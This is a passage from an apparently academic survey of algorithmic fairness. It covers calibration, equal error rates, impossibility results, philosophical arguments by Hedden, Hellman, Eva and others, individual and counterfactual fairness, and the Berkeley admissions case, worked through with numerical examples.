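Another way to relax the criteria is to keep calibration exact and drop one of the two balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is often possible, though the method is unattractive. The developer takes the group with the better predictions, picks a share α of its members at random, and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because people picked at random repay at the base rate on average. As α rises, the average score of this group's good payers falls until it matches that of the other group's good payers.

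For the lender, good payers average 0.68 in A, where the base rate is 0.50. If good payers in B averaged 0.60, then

α = (0.68 − 0.60)/(0.68 − 0.50) ≈ 0.44

and 44% of A's applicants would get a score of 0.5 by lottery. But good payers in B actually average 0.50, which makes α equal to 1, so everyone in A gets 0.5. The lender can no longer tell A's good payers from its defaulters, and with its threshold at 0.5 it has to approve all of them or none. Meanwhile, the gap between the defaulters' averages grows from about 8 points to about 26.

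Equalizing the defaulters' averages instead is just as bad, because it requires giving everyone in B a score of 0.32, and then nobody in B gets a loan.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated scores can achieve this equality with fewer errors, assuming the developer can't improve predictions for the group that has the worse ones. They raise two objections to their own method, that it achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group and that the people who get worse predictions are chosen at random. On the Adult census data, they could equalize the average scores of high-earning men and women, but the gap among low earners widened. On a heart disease dataset, they equalized a weighted sum of the two errors between middle-aged people and seniors with almost no increase in errors, because the sums were nearly equal to begin with.

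The method failed on COMPAS because equalizing the average scores of people who were not rearrested would have required scores for white defendants that were less informative than giving all of them the group average. The researchers conclude that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may often be better than pursuing a weakened version of both.

### Calibrated scores with equal errors in the decisions

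*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) presents a less destructive method, which requires calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. The theorem about scores doesn't forbid this, because good payers' average scores can still differ between groups.

Suppose the lender approves all 20 people in B with a score of 0.8, plus six or seven of the 80 with a score of 0.2, chosen by lottery. In A it approves only about 34 of the 50 people with a score of 0.8, also by lottery. On average, this gives:

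| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People approved | 33.8 | 26.5 |
| Good payers approved | 54% | 54% |
| Defaulters approved | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Repayment rate of approved people | 80% | 65% |
| Repayment rate of refused people | 35% | 20% |

The lender then replaces each person's score with the repayment rate for their group and decision, shown in the last two rows. In A, approved people get 0.80 and refused people get 0.35, while in B they get 0.65 and 0.20. These scores are calibrated within both groups, and a single threshold of 0.5 reproduces the decisions and their equal error rates.

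The new decisions are less accurate, with about 54 mistakes among the 200 applicants, compared with 40 for the original classifier. About 16 people in A who had an 80% chance of repaying are now denied loans. Positive predictive values also remain unequal, at 80% and 65%, as the identity requires. The lender also has to know an applicant's group to calculate the new score, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

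Reich and Vijaykumar give exact conditions for when such scores exist. In each group, approved people must repay at a rate no lower than the threshold, and refused people at a rate below it. The features must also be informative enough to produce such decisions with the same error rates in both groups. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.7, its current model would not be good enough, and it could satisfy the conditions only by approving nobody.

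The lender's threshold also has to be known in advance. The new scores work for any threshold between 0.35 and 0.65, but a second bank that used them with a threshold of 0.7 would refuse everyone in B while still approving about 34 people in A. Reich and Vijaykumar can design scores for a chosen range of thresholds, with some loss of accuracy. Someone who publishes a dataset or a score without knowing which threshold its users will choose can't offer this guarantee.

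The researchers removed the gap in error rates on COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated, using a threshold of 0.54. This is compatible with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues reported, because Pleiss's team was trying to equalize average scores.

The second test used a US survey of about 26,000 adults to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments. Reich and Vijaykumar equalized only the true positive rate. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of good payers with more education and 66.1% of those with less, and the adjusted scores brought both to 72.7%. By their measure, the lender's loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532, and requiring calibration did not increase it further. Leaving sensitive features out of the model was worse for the lender and both groups, with a loss of 0.591 and loans for only 60.3% of good payers with more education and 51.8% of those with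 less.

### Which criteria can hold together exactly

Defrance and De Bie (2023) approached the question from the other side and listed the combinations of criteria that a classifier can satisfy exactly when base rates differ. They considered seven quantities that might be equal across groups: the approval rate, the two error rates, positive predictive value, the false omission rate (the share of refused people who would have repaid), accuracy, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. Any two of the seven can be equal at once, but no four can. Of the 35 possible sets of three, only five work:

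| Equal in both groups | What this requires when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Approval rate and both error rates | Good payers and defaulters get loans at the same rate, as in a lottery |
| Both error rates and accuracy | The false positive rate equals the false negative rate |
| False negative rate, positive predictive value and error ratio | Nothing extra, since any two imply the third |
| False positive rate, false omission rate and error ratio | Nothing extra, since any two imply the third |
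| Positive predictive value, false omission rate and accuracy | A yes and a no are equally reliable |

The first set counts as possible only because Defrance and De Bie's definition doesn't require a classifier to be useful. The second is much easier to approximate than the combination at issue in the COMPAS dispute. Bell and colleagues' formula for it implies that about 80% of all pairs of error rates satisfy it when base rates differ by 18 points and the tolerance is 5 points. A claim that "three fairness metrics" hold at once therefore means little unless it names the metrics.

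The lender's original classifier already satisfies the last set but fails separation. Its yes and no predictions are each right 80% of the time in both groups, so its overall accuracy is also 80% in both.

Seven pairs can't be extended to any set of three, which brings the number of maximal combinations to twelve. One of these pairs is equal approval rates with equal positive predictive values. The lender could achieve both by approving only 20 of the 50 people in A with a score of 0.8, chosen at random, alongside the 20 it approves in B. In each group 16 of the 20 would repay, but the lender would turn away 24 people in A who would repay and whom it now approves. Defrance and De Bie don't settle which of the twelve combinations are worth having. They regard the combinations' practical, ethical and legal meaning as perhaps the most important question for further work.

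## Whether fairness requires any of these criteria

The theorems show that certain equalities can't all hold when base rates differ. This makes every imperfect tool unfair in such cases only if fairness requires all of those equalities. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden quotes several scholars who took the theorems to mean that unbiased prediction is impossible. He argues instead that fairness requires at most one of the criteria, calibration within groups.

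### People, coins and rooms

Hedden imagines a lottery that gives each person a weighted coin, with a label stating its chance of landing heads. Another lottery sends each person to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor takes the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In Hedden's example, each set of coins lands heads exactly as often as the labels imply:

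| Room | People | Score | Prediction | Coins that land heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.75 | Heads | 9 |
| A | 8 | 0.125 | Tails | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | Heads | 6 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | Tails | 4 |

Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal and the theorems don't rule anything out. Even so, the rooms differ on nearly every measure:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
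| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that were right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that were right | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that were wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden tests eleven criteria from the literature, and the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups. It violates the eight in the table and two more that compare ratios, such as the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is 3 in A and 1 in B.

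The argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, then fairness doesn't require that criterion.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor violates every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.

Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require any of the other ten criteria. Arithmetic shows that the coin predictor violates them, and a criterion that a fair predictor can violate isn't strictly a requirement of fairness, so the argument depends mostly on whether the coin predictor is fair. Hedden uses "unfair" to mean unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. The predictor ignores the rooms, the rooms had no influence on who got which coin, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden adds that the predictor still wouldn't treat anyone differently because of their room if prizes and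 penalties were attached to its predictions. This responds to the objection that predictions can't be unfair when nobody acts on them.

The same example can use borrowers instead of coins. Suppose that borrowers with a score of x have a chance x of repaying, and that someone then sorts them into rooms by lottery. Error rates may again differ between the rooms. Past injustice may have shaped the borrowers' incomes and debts, but the scores are still not unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

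If this is right, the theorems don't show that every tool must be unfair. Calibration within groups conflicts with the other criteria, but a developer who satisfies calibration and violates the others hasn't necessarily wronged anyone. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness. A predictor might also have to ignore group membership, for example, though Hedden would give up that condition if it conflicted with calibration. The two would conflict if the coins had no labels and everyone in A had a 0.1 coin and everyone in B a 0.3 coin, because only a predictor that used the rooms could be calibrated in both.

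### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because B's coins are closer to 0.5 and so harder to call. Corbett-Davies and Goel brought this problem into the debate about algorithms under the name infra-marginality. A marginal person is someone whose score is right at the threshold. As Hedden describes their view, fairness means holding marginal people in every group to the same standard. But error rates also depend on everyone further from the threshold, and groups can differ in how many such people they have.

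With calibrated scores, a group that has n<sub>s</sub> people with score s will have, on average, n<sub>s</sub>(1 − s) people at that score with a negative outcome. Its false positive rate is therefore

FPR = [sum of n<sub>s</sub>(1 − s) over scores above the threshold] / [sum of n<sub>s</sub>(1 − s) over all scores]

The decision-maker chooses the threshold, but the numbers n<sub>s</sub> depend on the group. In room A, the formula gives (12 × 0.25)/(12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.875) = 3/10. In room B, it gives (10 × 0.4)/(10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6) = 4/10.

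B's coins aren't informative enough for predictions there to match A's error rates, so the only way to equalize both rates is to make worse predictions for A. The predictor could call tails for a random 37% or so of the people in A with 0.75 coins, and heads for a random 30% of those with 0.125 coins. Both error rates would then be 40% in both rooms. This would double the number of mistakes in A from four to eight without making anyone in B better off.

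A lender's threshold is a better guide than its error rates to how it weighs its mistakes. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender b and a default costs it c. A loan to someone with score s is worth making if s × b is greater than (1 − s) × c, or equivalently if s is above c/(b + c). A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the two amounts equal weight. The lender in the running example uses this threshold for everyone, and still refuses 20% of the good payers in A and 50% of those in B. It could close that gap by approving people in B with a score of 0.2, but it would then be acting as if a default in B cost at most a quarter of what a repaid loan earns, while refusing people in A with the same score.

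The philosopher Robert Long uses this kind of reasoning against requiring equal false positive rates. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) quotes Long as accepting that people whom a tool wrongly labels can complain of an error, but denying that they can use their group's false positive rate to show that belonging to the group made an error about them more likely. In room B, where the false positive rate is 40%, people who get tails always receive a wrong prediction if they have a 0.6 coin and never do if they have a 0.4 coin, so the rate isn't any individual's risk. Someone with a 0.6 coin would get the same prediction in room A.

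According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Long holds that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risks and harms of error in each group, so everyone need not always face the same threshold. If an unnecessarily high bail does more damage to people in a poorer group, a court should set a different threshold for them. The size of the harm justifies the difference, and the resulting error rates might still be unequal.

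### People are not coins

Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races. Race has been a basis for oppression, and it influences both how people behave and which features are available to a model. Random sorting would also tend to give both rooms a similar mix of coins, so a lopsided mix would be due to chance, whereas a difference in scores between two races usually has historical causes.

Several philosophers think these differences undermine the argument. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who state in its subtitle that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, but a lender has to estimate a loan applicant's chance of repaying from how other people with similar records behaved. The estimate depends on whose records the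 lender has and which features it collected.

Unlike the coin labels, the lender's records don't contain everything anyone could know about the outcome. Suppose the lender could obtain rent records for the 80 people in B with a score of 0.2, and that these records separate 20 people with a 65% chance of repaying from 60 with a 5% chance. With the threshold still at 0.5, the lender would also approve those 20 people, 13 of whom would repay. The false negative rate in B would fall from 50% to about 9%, but the false positive rate would rise from 6% to 16%. The scores are calibrated with or without the rent records. So the original gap in false negative rates came partly from what the lender had failed to find out, and a different distribution of risk in B would have been a poor excuse for it.

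Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that predictions themselves can be unjust, apart from any decision based on them, and that what justice requires can depend on the social context. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve that accuracy without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. The encyclopedia also describes what David Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness." Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would repay a loan has more trouble proving it than a rich one.

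These replies seem right about most real tools, because few developers could claim to have the best possible predictor for every group. But they don't show that fairness requires equal error rates. A lender could have the best available data on both groups, use it carefully, and still make more mistakes about one of them. On Lazar and Stone's view, what matters is whether better predictions were reasonably available, and error rates don't show this.

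### Predictions and decisions

Part of the disagreement is about whether fairness is a property of predictions or of decisions. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that the search for a single criterion confuses the two. Predictions are meant to be accurate, while decisions are meant to allocate a resource, such as loans, in the way that does the most good in that context. On this view, fairness is a separate problem at each stage, so the lender's scores could be fair even if its decision to refuse everyone below 0.5 was unfair.

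Hedden likewise allows that a fair predictor can contribute to an unjust result. He compares this with a city that charges drivers to enter the centre at rush hour, which reduces traffic but is hardest on the poor. The city could keep the charge for everyone and cut poor drivers' taxes instead of exempting them. A government could similarly leave a risk score alone and use different thresholds, reform the courts or pay reparations. Such remedies are less helpful to a company that sells a model and has no power over taxes or courts. Hedden accepts that changing the model may then be best, but denies that this shows the model itself was unfair.

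Beigang has also proposed avoiding the conflict between criteria by comparing only people who are alike in every respect except group membership. For the lender, this could mean matching the 20 people in B who have a score of 0.8 with 20 such people in A, and 50 people in B who have a score of 0.2 with the 50 in A. On average, 26 of the 70 people in each matched group repay, so the base rates are equal, and independence, separation and sufficiency all hold. But 30 people in each group have no match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that matching assumes one can separate race from the traits that go with it. If lower incomes are part of what it means to belong to a race in a society, comparing only people with equal incomes leaves out some of the disadvantage.

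### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that Northpointe's measure, predictive parity, is about what to believe, while fairness is usually about what to do. Suppose a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit for damages. The evidence is the same, but wrongly convicting someone of a crime is much worse than wrongly making them pay damages.

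It would plainly be discriminatory to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants and a mere balance of probabilities for Black defendants. Hellman's proposal for detecting such a double standard is to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. An invented parole tool in the article shows how far these ratios can diverge:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
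|---|---|---|
| High-risk labels that were right | 60/80 = 75% | 16/21 ≈ 76% |
| False positive rate | 20/34 ≈ 59% | 5/62 ≈ 8% |
| False negative rate | 6/66 ≈ 9% | 22/38 ≈ 58% |

The tool appears to treat wrongly jailing a Black defendant as a minor mistake and wrongly jailing a white defendant as a serious one, though Hellman concedes that infra-marginality can make this appearance misleading. For example, the lender's ratio is 1 in A and about 0.12 in B, even though the lender uses the same threshold for everyone.

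Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion, not as unfairness in themselves. They give the people responsible a reason to spend money on checking whether the labels are accurate, and to ask whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. For example, if victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them makes them suffer again for a wrong someone else did to them. For the lender, this would mean checking the bank statements for lost payments and asking why people in B lost their jobs. Babic and Johnson King (2025) defend a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a difference in the ratio as initial evidence that the people using a tool don't care equally about each group.

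The ratio is an imperfect warning sign. In Hedden's rooms it is three times as high in A as in B, yet an investigation would find nothing wrong. In the lender's case, the 18-point gap in base rates would have been reason to ask the same questions before anyone trained a model. Hellman answers that the error rates show how the gap affects people, which makes the questions more urgent.

How much these criteria matter depends on what happens to the people a tool misclassifies. If a high-risk label led to help with housing instead of jail, a higher false positive rate would matter much less. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would also count the effects on people the tool never scores, such as crime victims, who often belong to the same race as the offender. Hellman denies that benefits to people who aren't scored can cancel unfairness to those who are. Suppose an exam gives too many well-prepared men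 low grades. Unprepared men who never took the exam may then find it easier to get jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it.

### Whether fairness requires calibration

Hedden's case for calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence whoever receives it. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8 out of 10 to people in eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. One of them is Emily, a white woman aged 20:

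| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The tool is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Deciding which group's figure applies to Emily is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem, which has no agreed solution. Testing more groups would help, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group as the people a tool got wrong. Hu concludes that calibration by race doesn't ensure that a score means the same thing for any two individuals. This undermines the usual argument for calibration, but Hu leaves open that there may be a better one.

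Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the scores. In their first example, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates their chance of enjoying a film. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch if the chance is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If Bob gets a score of 0.6 for films he has only a 0.4 chance of liking, he will watch them and lose 0.2 on average each time. The service discriminates against Bob by giving him worse guidance because he is a man.

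Equal error rates wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the service recommends equally many bad choices to men and women, but the men have a 10% chance of liking these films and the women have a 40% chance. The men lose 0.8 per film on average, and the women lose 0.2. This example is also a problem for Hellman's claim that accuracy is mainly about belief, because Bob acts on the scores and is worse off as a result.

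In their other example, a judge uses different thresholds for men and women so that, among people who wouldn't reoffend, the same share of each sex stays in prison. "High risk" then corresponds to different reoffending rates for men and women. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person the judge needlessly keeps in prison, and conclude that neither sex is worse off, so the judge doesn't discriminate. But they average the harm only over people who wouldn't reoffend. If 50% of one group and 70% of the other wouldn't reoffend, and the judge detains 20% of those people, the average harm per defendant is 0.10 in one group and 0.14 in the other. The scores behind the judge's labels are also still calibrated, so the example shows at most that fairness doesn't require sufficiency for yes-or-no labels, not that it doesn't require calibrated scores.

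Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition of discrimination Loi and Heitz use, goes further. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he points out that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and he sees no obvious reason to judge algorithms differently.

### Tracking base rates

Benjamin Eva rejects calibration as a requirement and proposes a weaker one. Eva's counterexample, which Hu reproduces, is a tool that scores drivers' risk from their credit records alone:

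| Drivers | Credit record | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Good | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young | Bad | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old | Good | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old | Bad | 5% | 10% |

A score of 5% is too harsh on old drivers compared with young ones, and a score of 10% is too lenient on them. If the four groups are the same size, these errors cancel out. Both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so Eva considers the tool fair to both. Hu doubts that most people would agree. An old driver with a good credit record gains nothing from the tool's leniency towards other old drivers, and the tool divides young drivers by a feature unrelated to their risk.

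Eva's alternative is base rate tracking. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defines it as follows:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

Eva's criterion rests on the idea that a difference in how a tool treats two groups needs a proportionate difference between the groups to justify it. The gap between the groups' average scores must therefore equal the gap between their base rates. The lender meets this condition because its average scores, 0.50 and 0.32, equal the base rates. The coin predictor also meets it, with an average score of 0.5 in each room, so Hedden's example doesn't count against the criterion.

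Eva also considers a version that compares ratios instead of differences, and doesn't choose between the two. The choice can matter. If the lender added 0.1 to every score, the averages would be 0.60 and 0.42. The difference would still be 0.18, but the ratio of B's average to A's would rise from 0.64 to 0.70, so the scores would pass the difference version and fail the ratio version.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the half of the condition that requires unequal treatment of unequal groups. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people think the screening is fair because it applies to everyone. Base rate tracking is also easy to satisfy with useless predictions. If the lender shuffled the scores at random among the people in B, their average would still be 0.32. The criterion can therefore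 be at most one requirement among several, which is how Eva presents it.

Replacing calibration with base rate tracking doesn't resolve the conflict between criteria either. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still incompatible with separation, except in trivial cases. The earlier calculation for scores that are too high by the same amount c in both groups shows why. Such scores satisfy base rate tracking, but they can satisfy both kinds of balance only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

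### What the words "free of bias" would then mean

The sides disagree most about whether a judgement about rooms carries over to races. If it does, unequal error rates alone don't make a model unfair, and someone who accuses it of bias has to point to something else. If fairness depends on a group's history or on who suffers from mistakes, no criterion can settle the matter without facts about the world outside the predictions. Each view would therefore ask something different of a certifier who wrote "free of bias":

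| View | What unequal error rates show | What a certifier would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | Possible evidence of a fault, but not unfairness | Calibration within groups, and possibly facts about how the model works |
| Hellman | A reason to investigate | That the labels are accurate and the model doesn't compound an injustice |
| Lazar and Stone | A possible injustice to a disadvantaged group | That no reasonable improvement was available |
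| Eva | Not necessarily unfairness | At least that average scores track base rates |
| Loi and Heitz | Unfairness in some uses but not others | How people will use the scores, and who is worse off as a result |

The lender's model would meet the calibration and base rate tracking criteria. Whether it would meet Lazar and Stone's standard depends on whether the lender could reasonably have obtained the rent records.

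Hedden's view keeps only one of the eleven criteria, but even that one is hard to apply to a dataset. The coins' labels state their true chances, whereas the lender has only recorded outcomes. If clerks lost 18 of B's payments, the scores for B would still pass a calibration test against the lender's records, but they would average 0.32 even though half of the people in B had repaid.

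## Fairness to individuals and causal definitions

The criteria so far compare averages over groups, so a model can meet one of them and still treat particular people badly, as Eva's credit-based tool did with old drivers who had good credit records. Individual fairness avoids this by comparing each person with similar people. Counterfactual fairness compares each person with who they would have been in another group. Neither definition mentions base rates, so the impossibility theorems don't restrict them directly. But even if a model satisfies one of them, its approval rates and error rates can't all be equal across groups when base rates differ, apart from the exceptions described earlier.

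### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assume that someone has supplied a distance d(p, q) between any two people, which is small if the two are alike for the purpose of the decision. The classifier may use a lottery, so each person has some chance of a yes. It is individually fair if

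|P(yes for p) − P(yes for q)| ≤ d(p, q) for all people p and q.

Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 could have chances of 70% and 60%, but not 70% and 50%.

Suppose the lender uses the difference between two applicants' scores as the distance between them, so people who score 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.6 apart. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.8 and nobody who scores 0.2. Their chances of approval differ by 1, which is more than 0.6, so the classifier fails. Of the rules that pass, the one with the fewest expected mistakes approves a random 60% of the people who score 0.8 and nobody else. It would make about 57 mistakes among the 200 applicants, compared with 40 now.

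Whether a classifier passes depends heavily on the distance measure. If the lender set the distance between the two kinds of applicant to 1, its current classifier would pass. But a rule that gives everyone the same chance passes under any measure.

### Who supplies the measure

Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, because they don't want the lender to choose its own. They also want it to be public and open to revision. Ideally it would capture the truth about who is similar, but they concede it will usually be only society's best approximation. They call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

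Even a simple measure of similarity involves contestable judgements. For hiring, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests comparing applicants' education and job experience, but someone would still have to decide how many years of experience are worth a degree. Dwork and colleagues think machine learning could help build a measure within one group, while comparisons between groups may need human insight. Those comparisons matter most for discrimination. To judge how close an applicant in B is to one in A, the lender would need to know both applicants' creditworthiness, the construct it can't observe.

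The lender could ask experts, but its 200 applicants form 19,900 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers asking a panel to judge a small sample of pairs, and notes that no method based on a sample can guarantee the inequality for every pair. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites Christina Ilvento's proposal to include a human arbiter, which makes the arbiter's judgement part of the definition of fairness.

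### When individual fairness conflicts with independence

Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on how far two groups' approval rates can differ under an individually fair classifier. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap is the Wasserstein distance between the groups, a measure that Friedler and colleagues also use. To make the scores in the lender's group A match group B's, 30% of A's members would have to move from 0.8 to 0.2, a distance of 0.6, so the largest possible gap is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. The 60% lottery reaches this limit, because it approves 30 people in A and 12 in B.

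Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal approval rates only if the groups are already close under the measure. Otherwise, insisting on independence as well can make the classifier useless. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with two loan advertisements, one of which offers better terms. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 100 of them from a minority:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
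| Low credit scores | 90 | 90 |
| High credit scores | 10 | 810 |

If the measure puts people with similar credit scores close together, everyone in a row must have the same chance of seeing the better offer. Since the minority is mostly in one row and the majority mostly in the other, the two groups can have equal chances overall only if the two rows have equal chances. The advertiser would then have to ignore credit scores.

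Without independence, however, the advertiser can abuse the rule by replacing the worse offer with a hostile message. This would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority, even though the advertiser would still be treating people with similar scores alike.

Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring equal rates between groups and applying the similarity rule strictly only within each group. Another solution is to change the similarity measure so that the strongest people in a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest people elsewhere, on the grounds that unequal opportunities have hidden their potential. Both are decisions about how to compare people across groups, which supporters of different group criteria also disagree about.

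### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, replace the similarity measure with a causal model. This is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its causes, some of which nobody has recorded. A decision D is counterfactually fair if, for a person in group B with features x,

P(D<sub>Z←A</sub> = 1 | X = x, Z = B) = P(D<sub>Z←B</sub> = 1 | X = x, Z = B)

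and likewise for people in A. Here D<sub>Z←A</sub> is the decision the person would have received as a member of A, after allowing for every feature that group membership would have changed.

In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Arrows from causes to effects give this diagram:

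race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to a particular race. A driver of that race with a liking of 5 has an aggressiveness of 3. If they had belonged to another race, their aggressiveness would still be 3, but their liking for red would also be 3. An insurer that bases prices on colour alone would therefore charge this driver more because of race. It can avoid this by subtracting 2 from the liking of drivers of that race, which recovers the same aggressiveness in both cases. The insurer needs to know a driver's race to make this correction, so deleting the race column would make the price unfair.

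Kusner and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of US law students, using a survey of 21,790 students. They believed race and sex had influenced the students' entrance scores and earlier grades, so they estimated an unrecorded variable, "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of both. Predictions based on this estimate had a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex.

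### Whether this escapes the theorems

Kusner and colleagues argue that their definition makes the conflict between the group criteria irrelevant. If belonging to a group affects whether people repay, they say, the lender should predict only the part of repayment that group membership doesn't influence, and base its decisions on that. That part has the same distribution in both groups, so the base rates are equal and the theorems no longer rule out meeting the group criteria together.

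This works by changing what the model predicts. Suppose the lender's records are accurate, and people in B defaulted more often because employers laid them off first. A counterfactually fair model would disregard the effect of the layoffs. But if an auditor compared its decisions with actual repayments, the base rates would still be 50% and 32%, and the conflict would return. The disagreement is then about which outcome to measure the rates against, rather than which rates should be equal.

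The unequal outcomes also affect the people involved. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses two law school applicants with the same grades, one of whom has a disability that lowers grades. This applicant would have had better grades without the disability, and the other would have had worse grades with it, so a predictor that averages each applicant's actual and hypothetical grades would rank the disabled applicant higher. Silva, who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, acknowledges that law school may be just as hard for this person as earlier education was, so admission might not benefit them. Silva argues that institutions should share the cost of failure, for example by using public funds or tax incentives to reduce the risk of a loan. A lender acting alone can do little of this.

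### Assumptions that no experiment can test

A causal model makes claims about what would have happened to the same person in another group, which nobody can observe. Silva gives a mathematical example of the difficulty, and a simpler version of it uses only income. Suppose half of each group has a high income, and the lender approves exactly those people. Approval rates are equal, so independence holds. Now consider two possible worlds:

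- Everyone would have had the same income in the other group. The lender's rule is counterfactually fair.
- Everyone with a high income would have had a low one in the other group, and the reverse. The rule is unfair to everybody.

The lender's records look the same in both worlds. Even an experiment that could assign people to groups at random could not tell the two worlds apart, because it would show each person's income in only one group. So independence doesn't imply counterfactual fairness, and the lender can't determine which world it is in from any amount of data.

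Kusner and colleagues accept that such causal assumptions are generally impossible to falsify and call them conjectures. If experts disagree about the causal model, they suggest making predictions approximately fair under several models at once. Kilbertus gives an example of two causal diagrams that produce exactly the same data but lead to different conclusions about fairness. Kilbertus also develops tools for calculating how unfair a classifier could become if unrecorded causes made the assumed model wrong by a given amount. These tools can show how much a conclusion depends on an assumption, but someone still has to judge how large an error is plausible.

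### Berkeley's graduate admissions

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programmes. The following figures for six large departments come from *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, except that the 835 men listed there for department A have been changed to 825 to match the total of 2,691 men in *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data*.

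| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but a much lower rate overall. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happened because 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. If men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, with the admission rates unchanged, the overall rates would have been about 39% for men and 43% for women.

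A causal diagram of the case has two paths from sex to admission:

sex → department → admission

sex → admission

Plain counterfactual fairness counts both paths as unfair. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that it implies independence in this case. Berkeley would therefore fail. Path-specific fairness lets someone declare a path acceptable. A decision is then fair if it would stay the same were the applicant's sex different only along the unfair paths, with everything on the fair paths left as it was. For Berkeley, this means imagining that a woman applies to the same department but writes "male" on the form.

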